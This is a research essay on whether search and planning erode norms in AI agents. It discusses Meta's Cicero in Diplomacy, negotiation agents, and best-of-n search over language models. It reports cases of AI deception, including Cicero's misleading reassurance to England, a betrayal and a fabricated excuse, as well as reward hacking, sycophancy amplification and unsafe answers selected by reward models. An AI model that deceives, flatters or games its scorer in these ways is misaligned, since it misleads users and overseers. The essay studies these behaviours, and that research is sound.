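Cicero's value function also leaves out much of the harm that betrayal can do to Cicero later in the game. Its inputs include the board and recent orders, but not the messages. It therefore gives the position after an attack the same value whether Cicero broke a promise to the neighbour it attacked or had never messaged them. Messages do affect which moves Cicero predicts for that neighbour this turn, so a promise of peace could even raise the estimated value of an attack, if Cicero predicts that the neighbour will leave its border undefended. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero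 doesn't model how its messages might affect relationships later in the game. This makes Cicero too likely to break a promise, but also means that it can't plan to build up someone's trust over several turns in order to exploit it.

Two other features allow Cicero to mislead people without planning to. It recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a statement that was accurate when sent can become false before the turn ends. The planner also chooses Cicero's move only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model receives moves predicted by an imitation model, so a promise about next year may reflect what a person would typically offer rather than anything Cicero has planned.

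### Did Cicero lie?

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told they were playing a bot. Its average score was 25.8%, and theirs was 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke with. Meta AI presented a video of its play under the heading "Using honesty as a tactic".

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the published transcripts and reached the opposite conclusion, calling Cicero "an expert liar". Park later told Courthouse News that Cicero was "a master of deception". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the charge. Park and colleagues give three kinds of example, which probably have different causes.

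In the most serious case, Cicero, playing France, agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea, and reports back to Germany that they are ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated, and argue that a change of mind can't explain it because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England.

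England was certainly misled, but the order of the messages doesn't prove that the planner chose to mislead. The reassurance was about what Cicero would do if something else happened, and the intents describe definite moves, not conditional ones. To reply faster in these games, Cicero also ran its conversation with each player on a separate, independent machine, so each machine could be slightly behind on what Cicero had told other players. Cicero could therefore have encouraged Germany and reassured England without any joint plan to deceive. Alternatively, the second filter could have favoured the reassurance because it kept England off guard. Cicero's recorded intents and discarded drafts from that turn would help show which explanation is right.

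Park and colleagues also describe betrayals by Cicero, such as attacking Russia after a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Search is a plausible cause, since a planner could easily do this if it were only weakly anchored to the imitation-learned policy and had no record of its promises beyond the conversation itself.

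Their last example is an outright lie. Cicero stopped responding for 10 minutes because of a technical fault, and later told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Search had little to do with this, since Cicero's planner considers only moves on the board and people write such things in online games. The designers had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce invented details about personal life, but this message got through.

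In December 2022, eight months before the survey appeared, Meta's researchers answered questions about Cicero on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They said that it sometimes changed its planned moves, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, added that Cicero's messages were sincere when it sent them.

The two sides partly define deception differently. Park and colleagues count any systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, whether or not the system intends it. By that standard, a filter that regularly hides planned attacks may well be deceptive. Meta's researchers looked at whether Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time. Even if the messages did match, a neighbour who relied on a promise would still lose territory when Cicero changed its plan.

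### Counting broken commitments

Transcripts chosen because they contain deception can't show how common it is. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this in 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing the remaining countries. A detector counted broken commitments, and people marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by the sender | Suspected by the recipient |
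|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | Not recorded | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 | 162 (7.1%) |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 | Not recorded |

The suspicions are poor evidence that Cicero lied. People suspected 162 messages from other people, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies.

The broken commitments are better evidence, but the detector makes many mistakes. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had flagged 39 messages, of which only 20 were correct (a precision of 0.51), and had missed the other eight broken commitments. It can classify a conditional promise as a definite one, and it can't detect a false offer of alliance that mentions no particular move. It could miss a statement like Cicero's reassurance to England, so a low rate of broken commitments is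 compatible with the deception that Park and colleagues found.

Counting broken commitments per message also favours Cicero because it writes more. On average, it sent each person about 25 messages per game, while people sent each other about 16. For each pair of players, Cicero broke about one commitment to a person every five games, and people broke about one to each other every four games. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. About half of the annotated human messages and sentences contained no information about moves, so the ideal measure would be the share of promises broken, which the study doesn't report.

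So Cicero probably broke its word no more often than people did, and perhaps less. But it may have lacked the skill to profit from lying. It succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people to change their moves, compared with 21.1% for people persuading one another. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". A planner gains from a lie only if someone believes it, so a more persuasive system with the same goals might lie more.

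Comparing Cicero with people also doesn't isolate the effect of search. The imitation-learned policy that Cicero builds on might have broken more promises than Cicero did, because nothing would have tied its messages to its moves, or fewer, because it wouldn't have searched for profitable attacks.

The language models that Shi and colleagues tested broke their word in more than half of scenarios, without a separate planner. That rate can't be compared directly with Cicero's, since many of Cicero's messages contain no promise. But the result does show that removing the planner wouldn't guarantee honesty.

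### What happens when a planner can break a contract

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, came closer to isolating the effect of lookahead. Their Diplomacy agents negotiate only through formal agreements for the next turn, either to leave each other's territory alone or to carry out specific orders. All the agents use the same trained networks, which stay fixed throughout the experiments.

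The basic agents look for good moves only among those their agreements allow. Another type, called a conditional deviator, can also consider moves that break an agreement. It simulates the next turn, assuming its partner will keep the agreement, then picks the move with the best predicted result. These deviators won two to three times as often as the basic agents.

This supports the claim that search weakens norms, at least when the score leaves out promise-keeping and nobody punishes a breach. It also shows that search is compatible with honesty, because the basic agents searched too. They had an absolute rule to keep agreements, whereas Cicero's anchor only slightly penalizes breaking a promise. Some of the deviators' advantage came simply from ignoring agreements, since agents that did so without simulating their partner's compliance also beat the basic agents.

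The researchers then gave the other agents a way to retaliate. Once a player broke an agreement with one of these agents, the agent spent the rest of the game trying to raise its own chance of winning and lower the offender's, weighting the two equally. When most players retaliated this way, conditional deviators won less often than the players who kept their agreements.

Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six retaliating agents. It kept its agreements until breaking one would bring a large enough gain and the other players were too weak to respond effectively. It honoured 99.8% of its peace agreements and won just 1.7% more often than the retaliating agents. In the games where it broke an agreement, it first did so on turn 82 on average, and those games averaged 101 turns.

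This agent, like the negotiator whose partners walk away from bluffs, was honest only while dishonesty would have left it worse off. Kramár and colleagues note that people sometimes play Diplomacy the same way, staying loyal until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

These agents could not converse freely, and they were trained without the penalty that keeps piKL close to human play. The designers also decided which agents could consider breaking an agreement. The experiments therefore show what lookahead does once breaking a promise is an option, but not how often a planner built on a human imitator would break one.

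### Experiments that would settle the question

The 2017 negotiation game offers the easiest test. Lewis and colleagues released their code and data, including what every object was worth to each negotiator. Researchers could count how often each of the four systems demands an object it doesn't value and later trades that object away, and how often people do the same. If lookahead encourages this kind of deception, adding only rollouts to the imitation-learned policy should produce more of it than imitation alone. Repeating the test with a simulated partner that walks away as often as people do would show how much the result depends on the planner's model of the partner.

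For Diplomacy, researchers could compare four versions of Cicero in games with people.

| Version | How it chooses orders | How it writes messages |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Predicts what a person would do | Predicts what a person would write |
| Separate planner | Search | Predicts what a person would write, without seeing the plan |
| Cicero without the second filter | Search | Describes the planned move |
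| Full Cicero | Search | Describes the planned move, but avoids messages that lower its expected score |

If the separate planner breaks more promises than the imitator, search makes an agent less reliable when nothing ties its words to its plans. If Cicero without the second filter breaks fewer promises than the separate planner, tying messages to plans helps. Adding that filter should mainly increase concealment, so researchers would also need to count misleading omissions. They could then raise λ from 0.003 to, say, 0.03 and 0.3, which should make broken promises rarer if search is causing Cicero to betray people.

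The researchers would need to save Cicero's intended move with every message. A promise that contradicts the intended move is a lie or a language error, while a promise that matches it but not the final orders reflects a later change of plan. Experts should check the cases the detector flags, since about half are false alarms.

Detecting a difference as large as 0.76% versus 1.5% would take roughly 3,200 messages per version if the messages were independent. That is about 11 games at the rate Cicero sent messages to people in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study. The real number would be higher because messages within a game are related.

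Simulated partners can't replace people in this experiment, because a planner has almost no reason to be honest with partners that hardly respond to the content of its messages. Bakhtin and colleagues tested versions of Cicero in games against six imitators, but measured only Cicero's scores. Full Cicero averaged 32.0%, while a version without intents or message filters averaged 35.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Sending about four times as many messages raised full Cicero's score to 50.4%. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so the imitators responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content.

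## Does search at answer time pull language models away from norms?

Search at answer time can pull a language model away from norms or bring it closer to them. The direction depends mainly on which answers get the highest scores, and can reverse with more search. Many experiments show that too much search makes answers less accurate, but few researchers have measured whether it makes a model more flattering, more deceptive or less like a person.

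The methods covered here leave the language model unchanged. Best-of-n chooses among complete answers, while reward-guided decoding uses a score to steer an answer as the model writes it, word by word or block by block. Tree search keeps several partial answers, extends those that score well and drops the rest.

The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. In the standard version, an answer that scores r points higher than another has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) of being preferred, so a one-point lead means a 73% chance.

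The starting model is rarely a pure imitator, because developers tune most chat models on human preferences before anyone adds search. The model's drafts therefore already reflect some optimisation for approval. Adding search to such a model shows the effect of further optimisation, which may differ from the effect of search on a model trained only to predict human text.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

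Imagine ranking every answer the model might give by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. Best-of-n keeps the highest of n drafts, which makes an answer at rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With n = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely and a middling one half as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that best-of-n returns gives the KL divergence from the base model:

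ln n − (n−1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly exact when the model has so many possible answers that the drafts rarely repeat.

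Best-of-n can return a particular kind of answer only if at least one of the n drafts is of that kind. If each draft has probability p of being that kind, best-of-n returns it with probability at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

| Drafts (n) | Maximum KL divergence | Maximum share of a kind that starts at 0.1% | Maximum share of a kind that starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 6.2% | 96.2% |
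| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 64.1% | over 99.9% |

For rare behaviour, this second limit is much stricter than the one on KL divergence. If the base model gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand times, a policy 3.17 nats away from it could give that kind of answer about 56% of the time, while best-of-64 can give it at most 6.2% of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn that a small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

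Best-of-n offers no such protection against behaviour that is already common. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that an early chat model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer. Behaviour that is rare on average can also be common on some questions. A lie that appears in one draft in a thousand overall might appear in half the drafts for the few questions that tend to prompt it.

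By the same arithmetic, best-of-n can also reduce violations of a norm. If each draft breaks the norm with probability p and the scorer always ranks such drafts last, best-of-n returns one only when all n drafts break the norm, which happens with probability pⁿ. Choosing from four drafts would cut violations from 20% of answers to 0.16%.

### Choosing block by block

These limits are much weaker when the scorer is used during writing. Suppose a model writes an answer in 20 blocks, and a scorer picks the best of four candidates for each block. This takes no more writing than drafting four complete answers. Each choice can make a block up to four times as likely, so 20 choices can make a particular answer up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely, compared with at most four times for best-of-4 on complete answers. The limit on the KL divergence rises from 0.64 nats to 12.7.

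The search would reach such a rare answer only if the scorer favoured the right block every time, so the actual change will usually be far smaller. The beginning of an answer is also hard to score. Under the piKL objective, the ideal method would multiply the probability of each possible next word by the average of exp(score/λ) over all possible continuations. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the number of continuations grows exponentially, so nobody can compute this average exactly. Practical systems estimate it, and their errors can build up from one block to the next.

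### Why the highest scores matter more than the average

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which best-of-n makes a behaviour more common. Let g be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and let U be an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n changes the behaviour's frequency by

n · Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's own answers. The frequency rises if answers with the behaviour have a higher average value of Uⁿ⁻¹ than the others. With n = 2, this just compares average ranks. With n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of 0.53 and one at the median gets practically none, so only the top few percent of scores have much influence.

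Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are sycophantic. Most are clumsy and make up the lowest-scoring 15% of all drafts, but the rest are charming and make up the top 5%.

| Drafts (n) | Answers that flatter the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 12.0% |
| 4 | 18.6% |
| 16 | 56.0% |
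| 64 | 96.2% |

The flattering drafts score worse than the others on average, so a developer who compared one draft with two would conclude that search made the model more honest. But with 64 drafts, nearly every answer flatters the user.

A mild bias that affects all flattering drafts equally changes the answers much less. Suppose half of the drafts flatter the user, scores follow a bell curve, and flattery adds a fifth of a standard deviation to a draft's score. Best-of-64 then raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to about 62%, and best-of-1,024 raises it to about 66%. So we can't tell how search will affect a model just from how much people like flattery on average.

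### When more search makes answers worse

A reward model only approximates what people value, and a large search tends to find answers that the model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then searched with a small reward model and judged the results with the large one. Their base models had learned from human-written demonstrations without preference tuning, so this study comes closer than most later work to testing search on top of imitation.

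In best-of-n, the large model's score for the chosen answers followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the scorer. The score rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting point at twice that d, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 64, the gain would disappear only at about n = 890,000. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

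Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. Their own formula, which also accounts for how much preference data the scorer learned from, fits the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%) for both best-of-n and a policy adjusted by the piKL rule.

Search can go wrong even when the scorer misranks only a few answers. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the scorer's ranking wrong only for the top 5%. From about n = 50 drafts, choosing less greedily gave results about 10% better than always taking the top-scoring draft. In a more realistic test, they trained small scorers on the judgements of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. With some of these scorers, more search improved the answers up to a point and then made them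 worse. When a scorer consistently disagreed with the larger one, it was best not to search at all.

A developer who finds one peak in true quality as n grows shouldn't assume that the curve has no other turns. Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, but they state it too broadly, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that, in the flattery example, the top 0.1% of scores went to honest answers instead. Flattery would fall to 12% of answers at n = 2, rise to 90% at n = 64 and fall again to 37% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if quality turns at most once along the scorer's ranking, for instance by rising with the score and then falling among the top scores.

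Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a scorer's mean squared error on the answers best-of-n chooses can be up to n times its usual value, because best-of-n makes any given answer at most n times as likely. The typical error can therefore grow by a factor of √n. A scorer that is usually off by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could be off by 0.4 on the answers it picks from 64 drafts. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate.

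In their experiments, though, the scorer's quality mattered more than the amount of search. A small model, Phi-3-Mini, answered school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K test, choosing from 8,192 drafts each time. Accuracy fell by 5.6% with the weakest scorer, OASST, but rose by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with three larger ones. On harder mathematics problems, all four scorers improved accuracy.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also used OASST, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 drafts.

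| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

OASST gave high scores to long, detailed answers whether or not they were correct. One wrong answer that also ignored the requested format scored in the 99.8th percentile. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the scorer and picking the most typical draft worked much better, giving 22.1% accuracy at n = 512. A network trained on the model's own answers to arithmetic problems measured how typical each draft was. With a poor enough scorer, staying close to the model's ordinary behaviour can work better than any amount of search.

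Tree search with an imperfect scorer has a similar problem. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares it with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. In the tree search, the scorer rated unfinished solutions and the search extended the highest-rated ones. Tree search did better with few samples, but its advantage was gone by 16. Considering more candidates at each step didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. The problem was worse on hard questions and on questions unlike those the scorer was trained on. Tree search probably loses its advantage because it can't recover once it wrongly drops every promising partial solution, whereas repeated sampling starts each solution from scratch.

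These results support the erosion argument only indirectly. They show that search exploits errors in the score, but getting a sum wrong doesn't involve breaking a promise or deliberately deceiving anyone. Long, confident explanations that contain mistakes are also common in human writing. We need measurements of safety, flattery and honesty to know whether search also erodes norms.

### Unsafe answers and flattery

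Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested safety directly. They collected 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and sampled 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a preference-tuned chat model. A safety filter, Llama Guard, removed the responses it classified as unsafe. A reward model then picked the highest-scoring response from the rest, and a separate classifier checked whether that response was unsafe.

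With a reward model called Beaver, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, and the same drafts, filter and safety judgements, the share instead fell to 6.8%.

Search could select an unsafe answer in two ways. Sometimes every draft that passed the filter was unsafe, which accounted for 1.6% of answers at n = 256 with either reward model. Otherwise, an unsafe draft outscored every safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The same amount of search on the same drafts therefore moved the model away from a norm or towards it, depending only on how the reward model ranked them.

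A filter that is more accurate on average wouldn't necessarily prevent this. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, only about one in 40 of the drafts that passed the filter was unsafe, and the unsafe drafts were much less useful on average. But the reward model's errors were five times as large on unsafe drafts as on safe ones, so a few unsafe drafts got extremely high scores. At n = 8,192, the search returned an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time.

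Evidence about sycophancy is also mixed. Sharma and colleagues scored answers with the preference model behind Anthropic's 2023 assistant Claude 2. When they optimised answers more strongly against this score, through best-of-n or reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a less sycophantic scorer from the same preference model by adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n gave more truthful answers with this scorer than with the original. Putting the norm into the score helped, as we would expect if search itself pulls neither towards norms nor away from them.

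The mixed result makes sense given what people reward. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

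*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, in three such datasets, preferred answers were only slightly more validating on average. Ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human preferences therefore don't teach scorers to favour flattery everywhere. But as the flattery example shows, we can't infer from a weak average preference what the highest-scoring answers will be like.

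### Searching for an answer the model agrees on

Some searches get their score from the language model instead of a separate reward model. A model can generate an answer or judge whether a proposed answer is correct, and the two methods often give different results. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses piKL to reconcile them.

Two players, a generator and a discriminator, share a language model and play a game. A coin toss decides whether the generator must give a correct or an incorrect answer. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses whether it was meant to be correct. Both score a point if the guess is right.

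The players could score perfectly with a private code unrelated to the truth. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator might say "Nairobi" to mean correct and "Honolulu" to mean incorrect, and the discriminator might interpret them that way. The remedy, as in Hanabi and Diplomacy, is to penalise each player for moving away from its starting policy, which comes from the language model's ordinary predictions. The players adjust their policies over 5,000 rounds, and the system then ranks the possible answers by the resulting policies.

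The researchers used the original LLaMA models, which had learned to predict text and had no preference tuning, so their setup is close to search on top of pure imitation. Their tests included HHH, which has 200 multiple-choice questions about being helpful, honest and harmless, and TruthfulQA, which has more than 800 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Method | HHH, 7B model | HHH, 13B model | TruthfulQA, 7B model | TruthfulQA, 13B model |
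|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual answer | 59.3% | 60.2% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| The answer the model judges most likely to be correct | 70.1% | 69.2% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Equilibrium ranking | 71.5% | 61.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Equilibrium ranking brought the smaller model much closer to the HHH norms and made the larger one more truthful. But most of the gain came from having the model judge answers, since judging alone did about as well as equilibrium ranking in three of the four columns and clearly better in the other. With 200 questions, the standard error on HHH is about three points, so the larger model's gain of 0.9 points from equilibrium ranking may be due to chance. Its HHH score rose to 70.6% when the researchers weakened the generator's penalty and strengthened the discriminator's, which kept the final ranking closer to the model's own judgements.

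Equilibrium ranking is more useful when the model is a poor judge. The smaller model got 68.2% of a set of easy science questions right by answering normally, 52.5% by judging, and 71.5% with equilibrium ranking.

TruthfulQA also shows that imitating people can conflict with being honest. A model trained to predict text will repeat popular misconceptions because people do. A search that replaces those misconceptions with true answers makes the model less like the average writer but brings it closer to honesty, a norm most people would endorse.

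Having no separate reward model removes one source of error but not all of them. If a language model is confidently wrong, its generator and discriminator will both favour the false answer. The tests also used short lists of candidates, with four options in most cases and 10 sampled answers in TruthfulQA, so they don't show what would happen with thousands of drafts.

### The missing test

Wachi and colleagues come closest to directly testing how the amount of search affects a norm, but they measured harmful content in response to hostile prompts. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy, using a preference model from 2023. Comparable tests of best-of-n seem to be missing for deception and for likeness to people. Wachi and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover tree search, which they suspect could favour unsafe answers more strongly. Most of these experiments used small models, far weaker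 than the leading systems of late 2026.

A good test of best-of-n would take fairly little compute. Researchers could take two versions of a model, one trained only to predict human text and one with preference tuning, and draw 1,024 answers to each question from both. Some questions would include a false belief held by the user. Others would give the model a reason to mislead someone, such as a fault in a product it has to sell. The researchers would label each answer for flattery and deception, then score it with several reward models, including one built to reward honesty. Shapira and colleagues' formula uses only the labels and the scores, so the researchers could calculate the effect at every n up to 1,024 from a single set of answers.

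Detecting a rise in flattery from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 questions in each condition, or fewer if the researchers compared answers to the same questions. The labels would need to be especially accurate for the highest-scoring drafts, because a large search picks from those.

Judges could assess how humanlike the chosen answers are by comparing them with human answers, without knowing which are which. Measuring the distance from the starting model wouldn't be enough, because preference tuning has already moved that model away from human text.

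Tree search would need separate runs, because the scorer affects which drafts the model writes. For the fairest comparison, both methods would write the same amount of text and use the same scorer. If choosing block by block makes rare behaviour easier to reach, tree search should produce more of it than best-of-n whenever the scorer rates that behaviour highly. But it should make deception rarer than best-of-n does if the scorer reliably penalises dishonesty.

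## Does the change come from searching or from training on what search finds?

Both searching and training on search results can move a policy away from human behaviour. In Diplomacy, training on the results of unpenalised search seems to have moved the policy further than search alone, and penalising every search during training prevented much of the drift. In language models, longer reasoning often goes with less cooperation, but most studies compare models that also had different training, so they can't show whether the reasoning or the training is responsible.

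### How search results become habits

Many game-playing systems, including AlphaZero, combine search and training in a loop. The agent plays against copies of itself and searches on every turn. Training then adjusts its policy network towards the moves that search favoured. It also adjusts the value function, either towards the final result of each game, as in AlphaZero, or towards the results that search predicted. The next games use the updated networks, so their searches start from a slightly different policy.

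In their 2021 work on DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues set out this loop for Diplomacy. If σ(a) is the probability that the search gives to a set of orders a, the policy network π learns by minimising

−Σ σ(a)·log π(a).

Behavioural cloning minimises the same kind of sum, with people's choices in place of the search's. Meanwhile, the value of a position s moves towards the average value of the positions that the search expects next:

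V(s) ← (1 − α)·V(s) + α·(r(s) + γ·Σ σ(a)·V(s′)).

Here a stands for all seven players' orders, s′ is the resulting position, r is any immediate reward, α is the size of the adjustment and γ discounts later rewards.

Small departures from human behaviour can compound in such a loop. Take the negotiator from earlier, whose bluff earns one point more than an honest offer and who learned from people who bluff 5% of the time. Suppose the network learns to copy the planner perfectly after each search, and the next search uses that network as its anchor policy. After k rounds, the odds of bluffing are (0.05/0.95)·exp(k/λ), so ten rounds have the same effect as one search with an anchor a tenth as strong. With λ = 1:

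| Rounds of search and training | Anchor updated every round | Anchor fixed on the human model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 12.5% |

Behaviour can still drift with a fixed anchor, because training also changes the value function. If later rounds raised the bluff's estimated advantage from one point to three, the planner with the fixed anchor would bluff 51% of the time.

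DORA's search has no anchor, but its networks still affect later searches. The policy network supplies the candidate orders, so an order that search keeps rejecting eventually disappears from the list. The value function comes to predict how games between copies of the agent would go, which may differ from how games between people would go. Suppose two allies can attack from either of two places, and one must support the exact move the other makes. Copies of an agent can settle on either place and do equally well, but a human ally may expect the other one.

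### Four ways to train a Diplomacy agent

Researchers have trained several Diplomacy agents that play without messages. The agents differ mainly in how much human data they use and where in the process they use it.

*DORA* starts from random networks and learns only from games among copies of itself. *DNVI* (deep Nash value iteration) uses nearly the same training loop but starts from policy and value networks trained on human games. *DNVI-NPU* ("no policy update") also starts from networks trained on human games, but it takes its candidate orders from the original human-imitation policy throughout self-play, so only updates to the value function affect later games. A second policy network learns from the search results and proposes candidates after training.

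*Diplodocus* also starts from human games, but it penalises every search during training for departing from the original imitator, which never changes. It replaces piKL's single λ with a mixture of values, and each player draws one at random every time the search replays a turn, to represent players who differ in how much they rely on habit or calculation. Diplodocus-High trains with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1.

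A mixture of λ values can represent people who are usually sensitive to small differences but occasionally blunder badly. Suppose two orders are equally common among people. If one has an expected score two percentage points lower than the other, an equal mixture of λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1 predicts that people will choose it 28% of the time. If the gap is ten points, the prediction is 13%. A single λ of 0.03 gives 34% and 3%, so it predicts far fewer serious mistakes.

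When Diplodocus plays a real game, it models the other players as having λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. On the opening turn it uses a larger λ, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

### Training without an anchor loses human habits

To isolate the effect of training, Bakhtin and colleagues compared agents that used the same search at test time but had networks trained in different ways. They also switched search off and measured how often each policy network's top choice matched the order the human player gave, using about 630 games that the imitator hadn't learned from.

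DORA and DNVI moved away from human play as training continued. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves accurately while becoming much stronger against six copies of HedgeBot, which searches using networks trained on human games. DNVI is the most informative case because it began by imitating humans and its accuracy was tested without search, so its loss of accuracy must have come from training.

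The training data helps explain the accuracy of Diplodocus-High's network. Half of the examples come from searches with λ = 0.1, a setting at which piKL matches human orders about as well as the imitator does, so the network keeps relearning something close to imitation. During real games the agent searches with λ = 0.0001, and the orders it chooses are probably less human than the network's.

Jacob and colleagues had earlier found that DORA matched only 29.1% of human orders and DNVI-NPU 37.8%. In the same study, unpenalised search on unchanged human-trained networks appears to have stayed above 40%. This suggests that training on search results lowers accuracy more than search alone does, even when the imitator still supplies the candidates. But the two trained agents came from an earlier project with somewhat different networks, so the gap between DNVI-NPU and plain search could have other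 causes.

The 2021 paper by Bakhtin and colleagues shows how the effect develops over time. They tested each agent against six copies of SearchBot, the earlier agent that searches with human-trained networks. An average player of the seven scores 14.3%.

| Agent | Training updates | Score against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Search on human-trained networks | None | 13.9% |
| DNVI | 100,000 | 20.5% |
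| DNVI | 300,000 | 18.6% |
| DNVI-NPU | 50,000 | 36.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 100,000 | 34.3% |
| DNVI-NPU | 300,000 | 28.4% |

Some training helped a lot, but more training reversed part of the gain. The fall for DNVI-NPU is about two and a half times its standard error, while the fall for DNVI could be due to chance. Freezing the source of candidates therefore slowed the drift but didn't stop it, presumably because the value function kept changing. Against six copies of DipNet, an older imitator that doesn't search, training brought no gain. Plain search scored 48.1%, while DNVI-NPU scored 45.6% after 50,000 updates and 35.9% after 300,000.

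Two separately trained DORAs were also incompatible. One copy of the first among six of the second averaged 7.5%, and the reverse match gave 3.2%. The two training runs differed only in their random starting points. Each run seems to have found its own conventions rather than a single best way of playing that people had missed. That would explain why a newcomer did badly whether it had learned from people or in a separate DORA run.

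### What the anchor added

Bakhtin and colleagues later retrained most of these agents with the same network design and put each into a mixed population of eight other agents. They also entered four of them in the tournament against people.

| Agent | Human data in training | Score in the mixed population | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeBot | Imitation only, no self-play | 14% | – |
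| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting networks | 15% | – |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting networks and candidates | 20% | – |
| BRBot | Starting networks and all six partners | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting networks and a fixed anchor | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting networks and a fixed anchor | 29% | 26% |

The standard errors are about 1 point for the population and 3 to 4 points for games with people. This BRBot is newer than Gray and colleagues' program of the same name. It learned through self-play to do as well as possible against six players that always act like the imitator.

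DNVI, whose self-play training started from human games, scored about the same as HedgeBot, which had no self-play training. Keeping the policy anchored to human play throughout training nearly doubled the score. The population somewhat favours Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in it use the same kind of anchored planner.

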